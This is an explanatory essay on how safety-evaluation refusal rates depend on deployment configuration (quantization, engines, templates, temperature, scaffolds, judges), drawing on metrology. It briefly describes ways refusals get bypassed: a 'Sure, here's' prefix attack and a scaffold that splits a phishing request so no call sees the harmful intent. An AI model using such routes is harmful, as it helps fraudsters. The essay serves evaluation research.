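# What a Safety Evaluation Measures When the Deployment Configuration Changes

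## How a safety score is produced

A safety evaluation scores how an AI system behaves on prompts or tasks chosen to reveal harmful, biased, dishonest or otherwise unsafe behaviour. Developers run these tests on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, before releasing them, and customers, regulators and researchers read the results. The result is often a single percentage next to a model's name. Producing that percentage requires the model, software to run it, usually some text in front of the user's message, and someone to decide which answers count as safe. A system's configuration is everything that affects its output besides the model's original weights (the numbers set by training), and users often get a different configuration from the one tested.

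In a hypothetical but typical case, a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and reports that it refuses 95% of harmful requests. The developer tested it at 16-bit precision without a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message). A company then ships a 4-bit copy in a phone app, with its own system prompt and tools for searching the web and drafting messages. How much can someone who installs the app conclude from the 95% figure?

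The test score is weak evidence of how safe the app is until someone measures how much each of those differences changes the result. The two setups share only the model's weights, and the app uses a rounded copy of them. The app may still be the safer of the two, since a cautious system prompt or a content filter could push its refusal rate above 95%. The easiest way to see where their results can differ is to follow one test prompt through the whole process. The example here is "Write a text message that will trick someone into giving me their bank password."

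### The machinery

The developer makes the weights. If the model is open-weight, an outsider can download the same file and check that it matches byte for byte. No later stage is as easy to inspect. A closed model runs only on machines the developer controls, so outsiders see a name and have to trust that the weights behind it stay the same. The phone app falls in between, because the company may have trained the downloaded weights further on its own data, and users couldn't tell from the screen.

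Precision is the number of bits that store each weight. At 16 bits, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes, too much for most phones. At 4 bits, it takes up about 4 gigabytes plus some overhead. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so a typical conversion program rounds every weight to one of 16 levels and stores a scale factor for each small group of weights, which returns the levels to roughly the right size. This conversion is called quantization, and each converted copy is a build. Developers, volunteers and hosting companies all publish builds, and the deployer (here, the app company) picks one. The file name often gives the number of bits, but an evaluator can't see the file if the model runs on someone else's servers. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, warns that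 different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. It asks evaluators to record the provider and "any known serving details", which implies that many details may be unavailable to them.

An inference engine loads the model's weights, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a score for every token that could come next. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) identified 200 distinct engines. They also reviewed 35,000 machine-learning publications and found that researchers rarely report which engine they used, although that choice alone could shift a benchmark score by up to 16.6 percentage points. Whoever hosts the model chooses the engine. In the running example, the developer chooses it for the test, and the app company later has to choose one that runs on a phone.

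The choice of engine can also affect the score. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) compared five frameworks on the same models and data and traced the differences in score to how each framework splits text into tokens, the template it applies, and its default settings. With Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, the weights could also differ. Someone who switches engines may therefore change three or four of these things without realizing it.

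### The text that goes in and the text that comes out

A language model receives its input as one continuous run of tokens, and a chat template marks where the user's turn starts and ends and where the answer should begin. The developer trains the model on one such format and normally publishes the template with the weights. If the engine applies a different template, the bank-password request may look less like a user's request and more like text to continue, and the model's refusal training may then have less effect. An outsider can read the published template but can't easily tell whether a given host applies it correctly, and the host may not know either. NAAIMES lists template misconfigurations, engine bugs and quantization choices among the faults that can degrade a model in ways that are hard to detect from aggregate results. It recommends comparing early results with the developer's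 published scores and investigating large gaps. This works tolerably well for evaluating a well-known model on a well-known test, but it would not help the app company much, because the company has deliberately changed so many things that a gap would not be surprising.

The developer tested the model without a system prompt, but the app has one, perhaps a page long, that sets the assistant's name and tone, forbids a few topics, and tells it to be as helpful as possible with drafting. The template places this text before the user's message, and the model processes both together. The deployer writes the system prompt and often keeps it confidential, so outsiders can read it only if the company publishes it or someone gets the model to repeat it. A test described as having no system prompt may still have included one, since some templates insert default text when the slot is empty.

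Then the model has to produce an answer, one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the engine turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores, and at $T=0$ the engine by convention always takes the top one (greedy decoding). Suppose that at $T=1$ the answer to the bank-password prompt opens with the "I" of "I can't help with that" nine times in ten, and with "Sure" the tenth time. The model then refuses on every run under greedy decoding, but under sampling at $T=1$ it starts to comply on about one run in ten, and an answer that opens with "Sure" tends to keep complying. The evaluator sets the temperature in a test, while the deployer sets it in the app or leaves the engine's default, and the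 user sees neither setting. NAAIMES notes that outputs still vary at $T=0$ for other reasons, such as the way a provider groups requests into batches.

In the developer's test, the model received one prompt and gave one answer. The app has a scaffold, a program around the model that splits tasks, calls tools or makes several model calls to produce one answer. Given the same request, the scaffold might have the model draw up a plan, search the web for how a certain bank words its notices, and then call the model again for a draft. The model can refuse at any of these calls, but it may refuse at none of them, because the last call may contain only an instruction to write a short notice in that bank's style, without the word "trick" from the original request. The deployer builds the scaffold or takes it from a software library, and outsiders mostly see its effects.

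The deployer may also add a filter that blocks certain requests before they reach the model. Whether a blocked request counts as a refusal depends on what is being scored. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of AI safety research priorities, distinguishes an AI model, which turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with components such as interfaces and filters. In those terms, the developer's 95% applies to something close to a bare model, while the person using the phone is using a system.

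### From an answer to a percentage

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the process up to this point as $R = L(P; \phi)$, where the system $L$ turns the prompt $P$ into a response $R$ under settings $\phi$ that include the system prompt, temperature and maximum answer length. They drop $\phi$ from the notation when discussing only one configuration, but headline scores tend to be reported without it even when there are several.

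Next, a judge decides whether each output counts as safe. The judge can be a rule, a person or a model. Formally, it is a function that takes the prompt and response and returns 0 or 1. The simplest judges search the response for set phrases such as "I can't". Others are human readers, or a second language model with written grading instructions (LLM-as-a-judge). The choice of judge matters most for mixed answers. Suppose the model says it can't help trick anyone, but then gives a usable message as an example of how such messages usually read. A phrase search would count this as a refusal, but a human who read the whole response probably would not. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish the judge from what they call the oracle, the verdict an expert would reach by applying the success criteria correctly. Evaluators rely on the judge's verdict because they don't have the oracle's.

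The evaluator picks the judge, and outsiders learn about it if the evaluation report describes it. When the judge is itself a language model, it has its own weights, precision, engine, template and temperature, so most of the stages above happen twice for each score. NAAIMES asks evaluators to check such judges against human judgements on a representative sample and to keep the judge's logs. That guidance covers capability tests and explicitly excludes refusal testing and AI agents, so applying it to the 95% takes some extrapolation. The extrapolation looks fairly safe for the serving settings, since a broken template alters a model's output whatever the prompt is about.

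The last step is to average the judge's verdicts. If the developer's test has 400 harmful prompts and the judge counts 380 refusals, the refusal rate is 380/400, or 95%. The evaluator chooses the prompts and the method of averaging. Outsiders can check the prompts if the evaluator publishes them, but evaluators have some reason not to, because later models may then be trained on them.

An average also hides how the failures are spread over the prompts. A 95% refusal rate could mean that each of the 400 prompts has an independent 5% chance of getting a harmful answer on every attempt. A user who tried each prompt ten times would then get at least one harmful answer on about 40% of them ($1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$). The same rate could also mean that the model fails on the same 20 prompts every time and never on the other 380, in which case ten attempts would still get harmful answers on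 only 5%. The difference matters to anyone worried about a persistent user of the app, and finding out which case applies requires repeated trials of each prompt.

Many safety studies instead report an attack success rate (ASR), which Chouldechova and colleagues define as the fraction of attacks that the judge counts as having elicited undesirable behaviour. An attack may be the plain harmful request or a disguised version of it. One well-known disguise adds the instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", which targets the choice between "I" and "Sure" described above. If every prompt is harmful and the judge counts every answer other than a refusal as a success, the refusal rate and the ASR add up to 100%, so a refusal rate of 95% means an ASR of 5%. Otherwise, they need not add up to 100%. For example, a badly compressed model that answers the bank-password prompt with gibberish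 has neither refused nor helped a fraudster, so its refusal rate can fall without a rise in its ASR under a stricter judge. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that most jailbreaking studies (tests of prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) nonetheless equate safety with refusal, a practice that other researchers increasingly question. Refusal is also a good sign only on harmful prompts, since a model that refuses every prompt, including harmless ones, scores 100% but is useless.

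Differences between two such rates are measured in percentage points (pp). If the app refused 90% of the same requests, its refusal rate would be 5 pp below the developer's figure of 95%. That would be a small relative drop in the refusal rate, about 5%, but it would double the share of requests not refused, from 5% to 10%.

### Why measurement science came in

Laboratories have dealt for a long time with results that depend on the instrument and the conditions, and metrology, the science of measurement, has developed shared methods for handling them. It has international reference texts. The International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM) fixes the terms, and the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM) sets out how to work out and state the doubt attached to a result. AI evaluation has nothing so settled. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the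 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has been open about this. On its research blog Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, wrote that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", much less whether the measurements are valid, and they pointed to metrology as a source of methods. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until the end of March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". (The centre has since changed its name and is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.)

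*The Singapore Consensus* made metrology for AI risk assessment one of its research priorities in 2025 because current approaches generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. It argues that better measurement would allow more reliable comparisons between systems and reduce the need for large safety margins. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, calls the field a wild west of incomparable results with "little in the way of metrology", but also gives reasons to doubt that all of metrology's methods will work for AI. Nobody has shown that amounts of safety or capability can be added together as lengths can, AI systems change over time, and their behaviour can vary dramatically with context. Perrier proposes using metrology for the hardware and borrowing from psychometrics, the measurement of traits such as intelligence and personality, for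 behaviour such as scheming. Refusal rates call for both approaches. Two laboratories can agree on a count of refusals once they share a configuration and a judge, but asking whether that count is a good indicator of safety is closer to what psychologists do when they question whether a test measures the intended trait.

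## The measurand: stating which quantity a score reports

An evaluator has to state which refusal rate a score reports before anyone can ask whether that rate is a good indicator of safety. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) calls the quantity to be stated the measurand. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand*, an entry in the third edition of the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), defines it as the "quantity intended to be measured". The second edition's wording was "subject to measurement", and the newer wording allows for an instrument that measures a slightly different quantity from the one its user wants to know. For example, a steel rod in a workshop at 23 °C is slightly longer than it would be at 20 °C. If the measurand is the length at 20 °C, a machinist can measure the warm rod and apply a correction.

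How much detail the definition needs depends on what the result is for. The GUM's example is a steel bar about one metre long. Such a bar grows by roughly 12 micrometres per degree of warming, so someone who needs its length to the nearest micrometre must specify a temperature. The GUM adds the air pressure, and possibly how the bar is supported. Someone who needs the length only to the nearest millimetre can leave all of this out, because a few degrees change the length by only a few hundredths of a millimetre.

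The definition of a measurand contains a finite amount of detail, and JCGM calls the measurement uncertainty that results from this definitional uncertainty. It is the smallest uncertainty that any measurement of that measurand can achieve in practice. The GUM gives the example of a sheet of material whose thickness varies. If the definition doesn't say where to measure the sheet, readings from different places all satisfy it. Making them agree requires a more complete definition, such as "the thickness at the centre", rather than a better micrometer. The GUM also warns that two laboratories can disagree about what looks like the same quantity because neither specified it properly.

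"The model's refusal rate" has the same gap as "the thickness of the sheet". It doesn't say where.

### Writing the quantity down

An expected value is a compact way to write the measurand of a safety test:

$$\theta(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim L_c(x)}\big[h(x, y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $D$ is the population of prompts, including how often each sort occurs, and $c$ is the configuration. The distribution $L_c(x)$ gives the probability of each output the system in configuration $c$ could produce for prompt $x$, and $y$ is one such output. For the phone app, $y$ would include any tool calls as well as the text on the screen. The scoring rule $h$ turns a prompt and an output into a number, here 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, though it could equally be a severity grade. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over infinitely many draws of prompts and outputs. The original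 weights don't appear because they stay the same throughout.

The developer's 380 refusals out of 400 give an estimate of $\theta(c)$. Another 400 prompts from the same population would probably give a slightly different estimate. If the sampling were repeated many times, 95 out of 100 estimates would fall within about 2 percentage points of the true value.

The evaluator has to define each symbol in the formula. If $D$ is "harmful requests", the evaluator must decide whether it includes disguised requests, and whether a request for help with petty fraud should count as much as one about explosives. Defining the scoring rule $h$ raises the problem of the judge and the oracle from the previous section. If $h$ is the verdict an expert would reach, a phrase search that labels a harmful answer as a refusal introduces a measurement error. If $h$ is the phrase search itself, its verdict is right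 by definition, but the score measures only how often certain phrases appear.

A workshop paper from the social-science side of the field, *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities*, describes something close to this formula in words. Its standard applies to any task that fits the template of measuring the amount of a concept in a population of instances. In the running example, the amount is the expected value, the concept is whatever $h$ scores, and the instances are pairs of prompts and outputs. The template has no separate slot for the configuration, so an evaluator who uses it has to include $c$ in the description of the population, which is easy to forget.

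### Five quantities called "the refusal rate"

Suppose that people use one model in three configurations. The developer's own chat service matches the tested configuration, refuses 95% of harmful requests and accounts for 60% of use. A cloud host's version refuses 90% and accounts for 30%. The phone app refuses 70% and accounts for the remaining 10%. At least five different quantities could then go by the name "the model's refusal rate", where $w_c$ is a configuration's share of use, $c_0$ is a reference configuration, and $S(b)$ is the set of configurations that someone can reach with an amount of effort $b$:

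| Quantity | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in one fixed configuration | $\theta(c)$ | 95%, 90% or 70% |
| Average over the configurations in use | $\sum_c w_c\,\theta(c)$ | 91% |
| Worst configuration in use | $\min_c \theta(c)$ | 70% |
| Worst (or best) result that effort can elicit | $\min$ (or $\max$) of $\theta(c)$ over $S(b)$ | 70% or lower (95% or higher), if the search covers these three |
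| Change from a reference | $\theta(c) - \theta(c_0)$ | −5 pp for the host, −25 pp for the app |

The average is 0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 70 = 57 + 27 + 7 = 91. This is close to the developer's figure, but it doesn't show where the failures occur. Of every 1,000 harmful requests, 600 go to the chat service, 300 to the host and 100 to the app. Each fails to refuse 30, so the app accounts for a third of the failures although it receives only a tenth of the requests.

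The weights also need a definition. An unweighted average of the three rates is 85%. The weights should be shares of harmful requests, which may differ from shares of ordinary traffic. If people with bad intentions learn that the app is permissive and move there, changing the split to 20%, 20% and 60%, the weighted average falls to 79% even though none of the three systems has changed.

The worst-case rate is attractive to a regulator because it doesn't depend on who uses which configuration. It does depend on the list of configurations, and adding to the list can lower the rate but never raise it. The lowest measured score also tends to underestimate the true worst-case rate. If ten configurations all have a true refusal rate of 95% and each is tested on its own 400 prompts, the scores will have a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, and the lowest will on average be a little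 over 93%. Reporting that score as the worst case would imply a difference between configurations that doesn't exist, so evaluators should first retest the lowest-scoring configuration on new prompts.

Elicitation is a deliberate effort to draw a behaviour out of a system. Capability evaluators want the best result, since a model that fails a task under a clumsy prompt may pass it under a good one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) places capability elicitation experiments alongside the design of the evaluation protocol, before the main run. A safety tester playing the attacker wants the lowest refusal rate, and may look for it in configurations that no company ships. The tester may also rewrite the prompts, in which case $D$ changes as well as $c$. The result means little unless readers know how many hours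 and attempts it took and what access the tester had to the weights. Even then, it bounds the quantity from one side only. If a tester gets refusals down to 40%, a lower rate may still be reachable, and failing to reduce them at all is only weak evidence that it can't be done.

To decide whether its 4-bit build is acceptable, the app company needs to know the change from a reference. That change leaves out the level, though, so a fall from 95% to 90% and a fall from 15% to 10% are both reported as −5 pp.

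Someone who reads "the model refuses 95% of harmful requests" with no configuration attached could be in any of the three situations, so the refusal rate in their situation could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. This 25 pp range is the definitional uncertainty. The sampling error with 400 prompts is only about 2 pp either way. Using 40,000 prompts would reduce it to about 0.2 pp but leave the 25 pp range unchanged.

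The list of five is not complete. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton on NIST's draft guidance, argues that accuracy is necessary but insufficient and that evaluators should make reliability an objective in its own right. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models, uses twelve reliability metrics taken from safety-critical engineering, and describes its findings as preliminary. For refusals, one measure of reliability is the chance that ten tries at a prompt produce at least one harmful answer. In the previous section, this chance was about 40% for one system and 5% for another, although both had a 95% refusal rate.

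The GUM deals mainly with measurands that have an essentially unique value, but it also covers phenomena that depend on a parameter or can be represented only as a distribution. For these, the measurands are the set of quantities that describe the dependence or the distribution. On that reading, answering "how safe is the model?" requires the function $\theta$ across many values of $c$, and a single percentage is one point on that function.

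### Which settings belong in the definition

A configuration has dozens of settings, and nobody can list them all. For each one that matters, the evaluator has to decide how it relates to the measurand. If the claim is about the phone app, the app's system prompt belongs in the measurand's definition. The engine's version and the way it batches requests may also change what the app writes, even if the definition doesn't specify them. The judge model's temperature affects only the record of the app's answer, as does a log that cuts off long answers before the judge reads them.

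To tell whether a setting changes behaviour or only the record, an evaluator can check whether its effect can be measured without running the model again. If the evaluator keeps the 400 outputs and scores them again with a second judge, any difference between the two scores comes from the judging, because the outputs are identical. Measuring the effect of batching or of the system prompt requires running the model again. Some settings that seem to affect only the record also change behaviour. For example, an instruction to answer with a single letter makes grading easy, but it also changes what the model writes.

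Metrologists have used the term "influence quantity" for a disturbing factor in two senses. OIML's *influence quantity* (2022), from the vocabulary of the International Organization of Legal Metrology, keeps the VIM's 1993 wording: "quantity that is not the measurand but which affects the result of the measurement". The GUM also uses this wide sense. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.52 influence quantity* limits the term to a quantity that, in a direct measurement, does not affect the quantity actually measured but affects the relation between the instrument's indication and the result. Its example is the temperature of a micrometer, but not that of the rod being measured, which may enter into the definition of the measurand.

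In the narrow sense, the judge's temperature is an influence quantity but the engine's batching is not. The wide sense suits AI evaluation better because many problems with safety scores come from settings that change the model's behaviour but aren't included in anyone's definition of the measurand. These settings would have no name under the narrow sense.

None of these labels belongs to a setting permanently. Take numerical precision:

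- The app company claims that its app refuses 95% of a certain class of requests. The app runs at 4 bits, so 4-bit precision is part of the definition.
- The developer claims that every build on its download page refuses at least 90%. Precision now varies over a list, and the definition has to include the list.
- A researcher claims that a new training method increases refusals. Precision is now an influence quantity, which the researcher can hold constant for both models or vary on purpose to see whether the gain survives.

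The setting is the same in all three cases, and where it falls depends on the claim. A note to JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement* likewise says that measurement presupposes a description of the quantity "commensurate with the intended use" of the result. The detail this description needs depends on the claim's strength as well as its subject. "The model refuses at least two thirds of these requests" is true in all three configurations of the example, so it needs no more detail than the length of a bar measured to the millimetre. "The model refuses at least 94%" is true in only one configuration, and the claim is indefinite until someone names that configuration.

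If the claim determines which quantity a score reports, an evaluator can choose the claim after seeing the scores. A developer who finds scores of 95%, 90% and 70% could say that the phone app, which scored 70%, was never in scope. Metrology has no special protection against this. The best remedy is probably to write down the claim, the configurations and the scoring rule before running the test.

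### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Evaluators need to define the population of prompts as carefully as the configuration. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators tend to report under one name. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those. In the notation above, $D$ is the fixed set itself for benchmark accuracy and the larger population from which that set is a sample for generalized accuracy.

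The two estimates may be nearly equal while their uncertainties differ a lot. Suppose an evaluator runs each of $n$ prompts $k$ times. Let $\sigma_W^2$ be the variance within prompts (how much the verdict on one prompt changes from run to run) and $\sigma_B^2$ the variance between prompts (how much the refusal probability differs from one prompt to another). If the prompts are a random sample and the runs are independent, then

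$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{\sigma_W^2}{nk}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\text{generalized}} = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{nk}$$

The extra term, $\sigma_B^2/n$, accounts for the fact that a different sample of prompts might have been easier or harder. More runs per prompt shrink $\sigma_W^2/nk$, but only more prompts can reduce $\sigma_B^2/n$.

If the model fails on the same 20 of the 400 prompts every time, a second run gives the same result, so the refusal rate on those 400 prompts is 95% with no sampling error. The rate on similar prompts still has a standard error of about 1.1 pp, and repeating the test won't reduce it. If instead each prompt has the same 5% chance of failure, the standard error is 1.1 pp for both rates, and ten runs per prompt cut both to about 0.3 pp.

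Many evaluators use one formula for every standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by $\sqrt{n}$. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of AI 800-3, explains that this gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. In the example with 20 permanent failures, the formula would give benchmark accuracy an uncertainty of 1.1 pp when the actual uncertainty is zero.

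Keller and colleagues tested this on simulated data and on 22 frontier models accessed through the providers' interfaces. They used three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy. Buyers who use rankings should care about this because some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer would then have good evidence that one model is better on the benchmark's questions, but not that it is better on similar questions.

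The report also recommends a tool that is common in other fields and rare among AI evaluators, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). In a simple version, the probability $p_{mq}$ that model $m$ answers question $q$ correctly depends on the model's ability $a_m$ and the question's difficulty $b_q$:

$$\log\frac{p_{mq}}{1 - p_{mq}} = a_m - b_q$$

The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data. On GPQA-Diamond, this method gave roughly the same estimates of generalized accuracy as plain averaging, with narrower intervals. It requires extra assumptions, for example about the shape of the curve. An analyst can check some of them against the data, and a failed check may reveal a problem in the benchmark.

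Analysts can also use mixed models to estimate things that an average can't show. The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the models found the questions, so either models struggle with different things from people or the labels weren't very good. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with the logic task, results on the table task varied less between runs of the same question and more between questions. Similarly, the same average refusal rate could mean that a few prompts nearly always work for an attacker or that many work occasionally.

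Extending this reasoning from accuracy to refusals requires some caution. GPQA-Diamond's questions plausibly resemble the wider set of science questions that someone could have written. But attackers write new harmful requests when the old ones stop working, so next month's prompts won't be a random sample from this month's population. The 22 models also ran in whatever configuration each provider was serving, so the intervals account for changes in the questions but not in the configuration. An evaluator could in principle treat configurations as a sample too, and estimate a rate that generalizes over both questions and configurations, but the three configurations in the example would be a very small, non-random sample.

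### From refusals to harmlessness

A completely specified refusal rate may still be a poor measure of harmlessness. Harmlessness is a construct, an abstract concept that people can't observe directly and must infer from what they can observe. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects its intended construct.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, take a framework for this from the social sciences, which have long had to measure contested concepts. It has four levels. For the phone app they might look like this:

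1. The background concept is harmlessness, with all the meanings that different people give it.
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, such as "gives no practical help to someone who is trying to defraud another person".
3. The measurement instrument is the set of 400 prompts together with the judge and its grading instructions.
4. The instance-level measurements are the individual verdicts, a 1 or a 0 for each answer.

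Wallach and colleagues object that machine-learning researchers appear to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument, with little or no explicit definition in between. The later version of the paper, *Position* (2025), names systematization, operationalization, application and interrogation as the processes that link the levels. Interrogation means asking whether the instrument and its results are valid, after which the evaluator may have to return to an earlier level. For example, an evaluator might notice that the app has a search tool and could paste a user's bank details into a query even if nobody made a harmful request. A refusal rate would not capture this, however carefully it was defined. The evaluator would have to change the definition of harmlessness and then the test.

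The formula $\theta(c)$ specifies which quantity a score reports, but not whether that quantity is the one people were worried about. Defining the quantity more precisely can make it less relevant to their concern. For example, an evaluator might restrict the measurand to plain English requests, with no system prompt, greedy decoding and a phrase search as judge. This removes almost all the definitional uncertainty and makes the result easy for other laboratories to reproduce, but it also moves the measurand further from what a parent or a bank would mean by a harmless app.

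In the workshop slides *Learning Machines and measurement-related issues*, measurement scientists Giordani, Mari and Wilson (2024) sort trained systems by how well anyone can define the quality of their behaviour. The measurand is well defined for a program that reads handwritten digits, because correct labels exist, but "not so well defined" for systems that write text, because people may not share criteria for judging the output. They compare evaluating a chatbot in conversation to grading an oral exam, and class the problem as unsolved and very hard.

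### Whether safety is a quantity

One could object that this applies the language of physics to safety, which isn't a quantity. JCGM's *[VIM3] 1.1 quantity* requires a magnitude expressible as a number and a reference, and safety has no unit like the metre or kilogram. Perrier adds that AI attributes such as alignment, robustness and fairness overlap or lack clear definitions, and that the theoretical basis for even ordering them can be tenuous.

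The objection fails for the refusal rate itself. A single verdict, "refused" or "complied", is only a classification, and the third edition of the *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* excludes classification from measurement. But that edition includes counting entities, and a refusal rate is one count divided by another. ISO/IEC's draft fourth edition (2026), which went to a vote between April and July 2026, calls such counts and ratios "quantities with the unit one".

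For safety as a whole, the objection is much stronger. The draft keeps the position that a property counts as a quantity if its values have a meaningful order, even when differences and ratios between them have no meaning. Safety may not meet even that weaker condition. Consider three systems and their refusal rates for three categories of request:

| System | Fraud | Weapons | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
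| A | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| B | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| C | 80% | 95% | 90% |

If "safer" means a higher refusal rate in most categories, A is safer than B, B is safer than C, and C is safer than A. Perrier points to the representational theory of measurement, in which numbers are legitimate only if they preserve the relations between the things measured. A basic condition of that theory is that such an ordering is never circular. A plain average avoids the circle by giving all three systems 88.3%, but it assumes that a refusal about weapons is worth exactly as much as a refusal about harassment. That is a value judgement, and the definition should present it as one. "The host's version is 5 pp less safe" therefore has no clear meaning, unlike "the host's version refuses 5 pp less often", which states a quantity.

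A different worry is that if the measurand includes the prompts, the configuration and the scoring rule, the score may describe only the procedure that produced it. Giordani and colleagues raise a version of this worry about the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. The test defines its measurand only implicitly, and they ask whether "intelligence" then just means whatever the test assesses.

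Metrologists accept measurands of this kind, and hardness is the textbook example. JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2023), an earlier committee draft of the fourth edition, discusses them under laboratory medicine, using the activity of a certain enzyme in blood plasma as its example. Laboratories can compare two results only if both come from the same procedure. Doctors still find the enzyme test useful because years of clinical experience with patients, not the measurand's definition, connect high values with liver damage. A refusal rate would need similar evidence, perhaps on whether apps with lower rates appear more often in fraud reports.

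The objection also doesn't account for the difference between $\theta(c)$ and the result of one run. The measurand covers a population of prompts, and the 400 in the test are a sample, so the score is a prediction of what another laboratory will find with new prompts from the same population. That prediction can be wrong, which would be impossible if the score described only its own procedure. The critics are right that the prediction doesn't extend to other configurations.

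*Measuring the Machine* (2026) goes further, arguing that test conditions help produce a model's outputs rather than reveal something fixed inside it, so the design of an evaluation is never neutral. It compares prompting to measurement in quantum physics, though only as an analogy. If this is right, and it probably is, there is no configuration-independent refusal rate for scores to approximate. Measurement is still worthwhile, as a simpler comparison with steel shows. A steel bar has no temperature-independent length either, but engineers know steel's expansion coefficient, so they can calculate the bar's length at 20 °C from its length at 23 °C with little added uncertainty. Evaluators have no such coefficient for converting a refusal rate at 16 bits to one at 4 bits, so they have to test the 4-bit build.

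## Quantization: whether a compressed copy is still the tested model

Deployers usually treat a 4-bit build as the tested model with a little noise in its weights, and capability results mostly support this. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) converted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, into 13 compressed formats and ran five benchmarks, which covered mathematics, common sense, knowledge, instruction following and truthfulness, but not refusals. The average score was 69.5% for the 16-bit original and 68.8% for one of the 3-bit builds, whose file was 73% smaller.

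The other possibility is that a quantized build is a different model with its own refusal rate, which may differ from the original's. Testing more prompts would then make any difference clearer. A slight disturbance, by contrast, should change some individual answers in both directions but leave the rate about the same. Knowing what the conversion does to the weights helps show which description fits.

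### How the rounding works

Take a group of four weights (a real group has 32 or more). In a simple 4-bit format, the 16 levels are the whole numbers from −8 to 7, multiplied by the group's scale. The conversion program sets the scale so that the largest weight uses the full range, which here gives 0.80/8 = 0.10, then divides every weight by the scale and rounds:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
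|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | −0.80 | 0.33 | 0.06 | −0.14 |
| Divided by the scale | −8 | 3.3 | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| Stored number | −8 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Restored weight | −0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Rounding error | 0 | −0.03 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

If the first weight were −1.60, the scale would double to 0.20 and the third weight would round to zero. One large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group, so smaller groups preserve the weights better but need more scales. If 64 weights share a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset, the format uses 4 + 32/64 = 4.5 bits per weight. With groups of 32 it uses 5 bits per weight, but people call both formats "4-bit".

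Download sites mostly label builds GGUF, AWQ or GPTQ. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular engine for running models on laptops, and a GGUF file can hold weights rounded in any of a dozen or more ways. Q4_0 works like the example, with groups of 32 weights. The newer "K-quants", such as Q4_K_M, divide blocks of 256 weights into smaller groups, also compress the scales, and may give some parts of the model more bits than others. llama.cpp's volunteers developed these formats by trial and discussion, and according to *Llamas on the Web* (2026), the design decisions behind K-quants "were never explicitly laid out".

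AWQ and GPTQ are rounding methods that use calibration text, a small sample that the conversion program first runs through the model. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) observed in *AWQ* that a weight matters more when its inputs are large. Their method multiplies such weights by a factor before rounding and divides the inputs by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged but shrinks the effect of the rounding error. If the third weight in the example is one of these and the factor is 2, the weight becomes 0.12 and rounds to 0.10. This acts like 0.05, so the error is −0.01 instead of +0.04. In a 3-bit test on OPT-6.7B, an older model, doubling the most important 1% of channels cut perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 23.5 to 11.9, compared with 10.9 for the original model.

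*GPTQ* (2022) describes a method that rounds weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. In the example, rounding the third weight up adds 0.04. If the fourth weight always receives the same input as the third, the method first lowers it from −0.14 to −0.18, which then rounds to −0.20. The two weights originally summed to −0.08 and now sum to −0.10, whereas plain rounding would have given zero. The layer's output is therefore closer to the original than it would be with plain rounding, even though the fourth weight is further from its original value.

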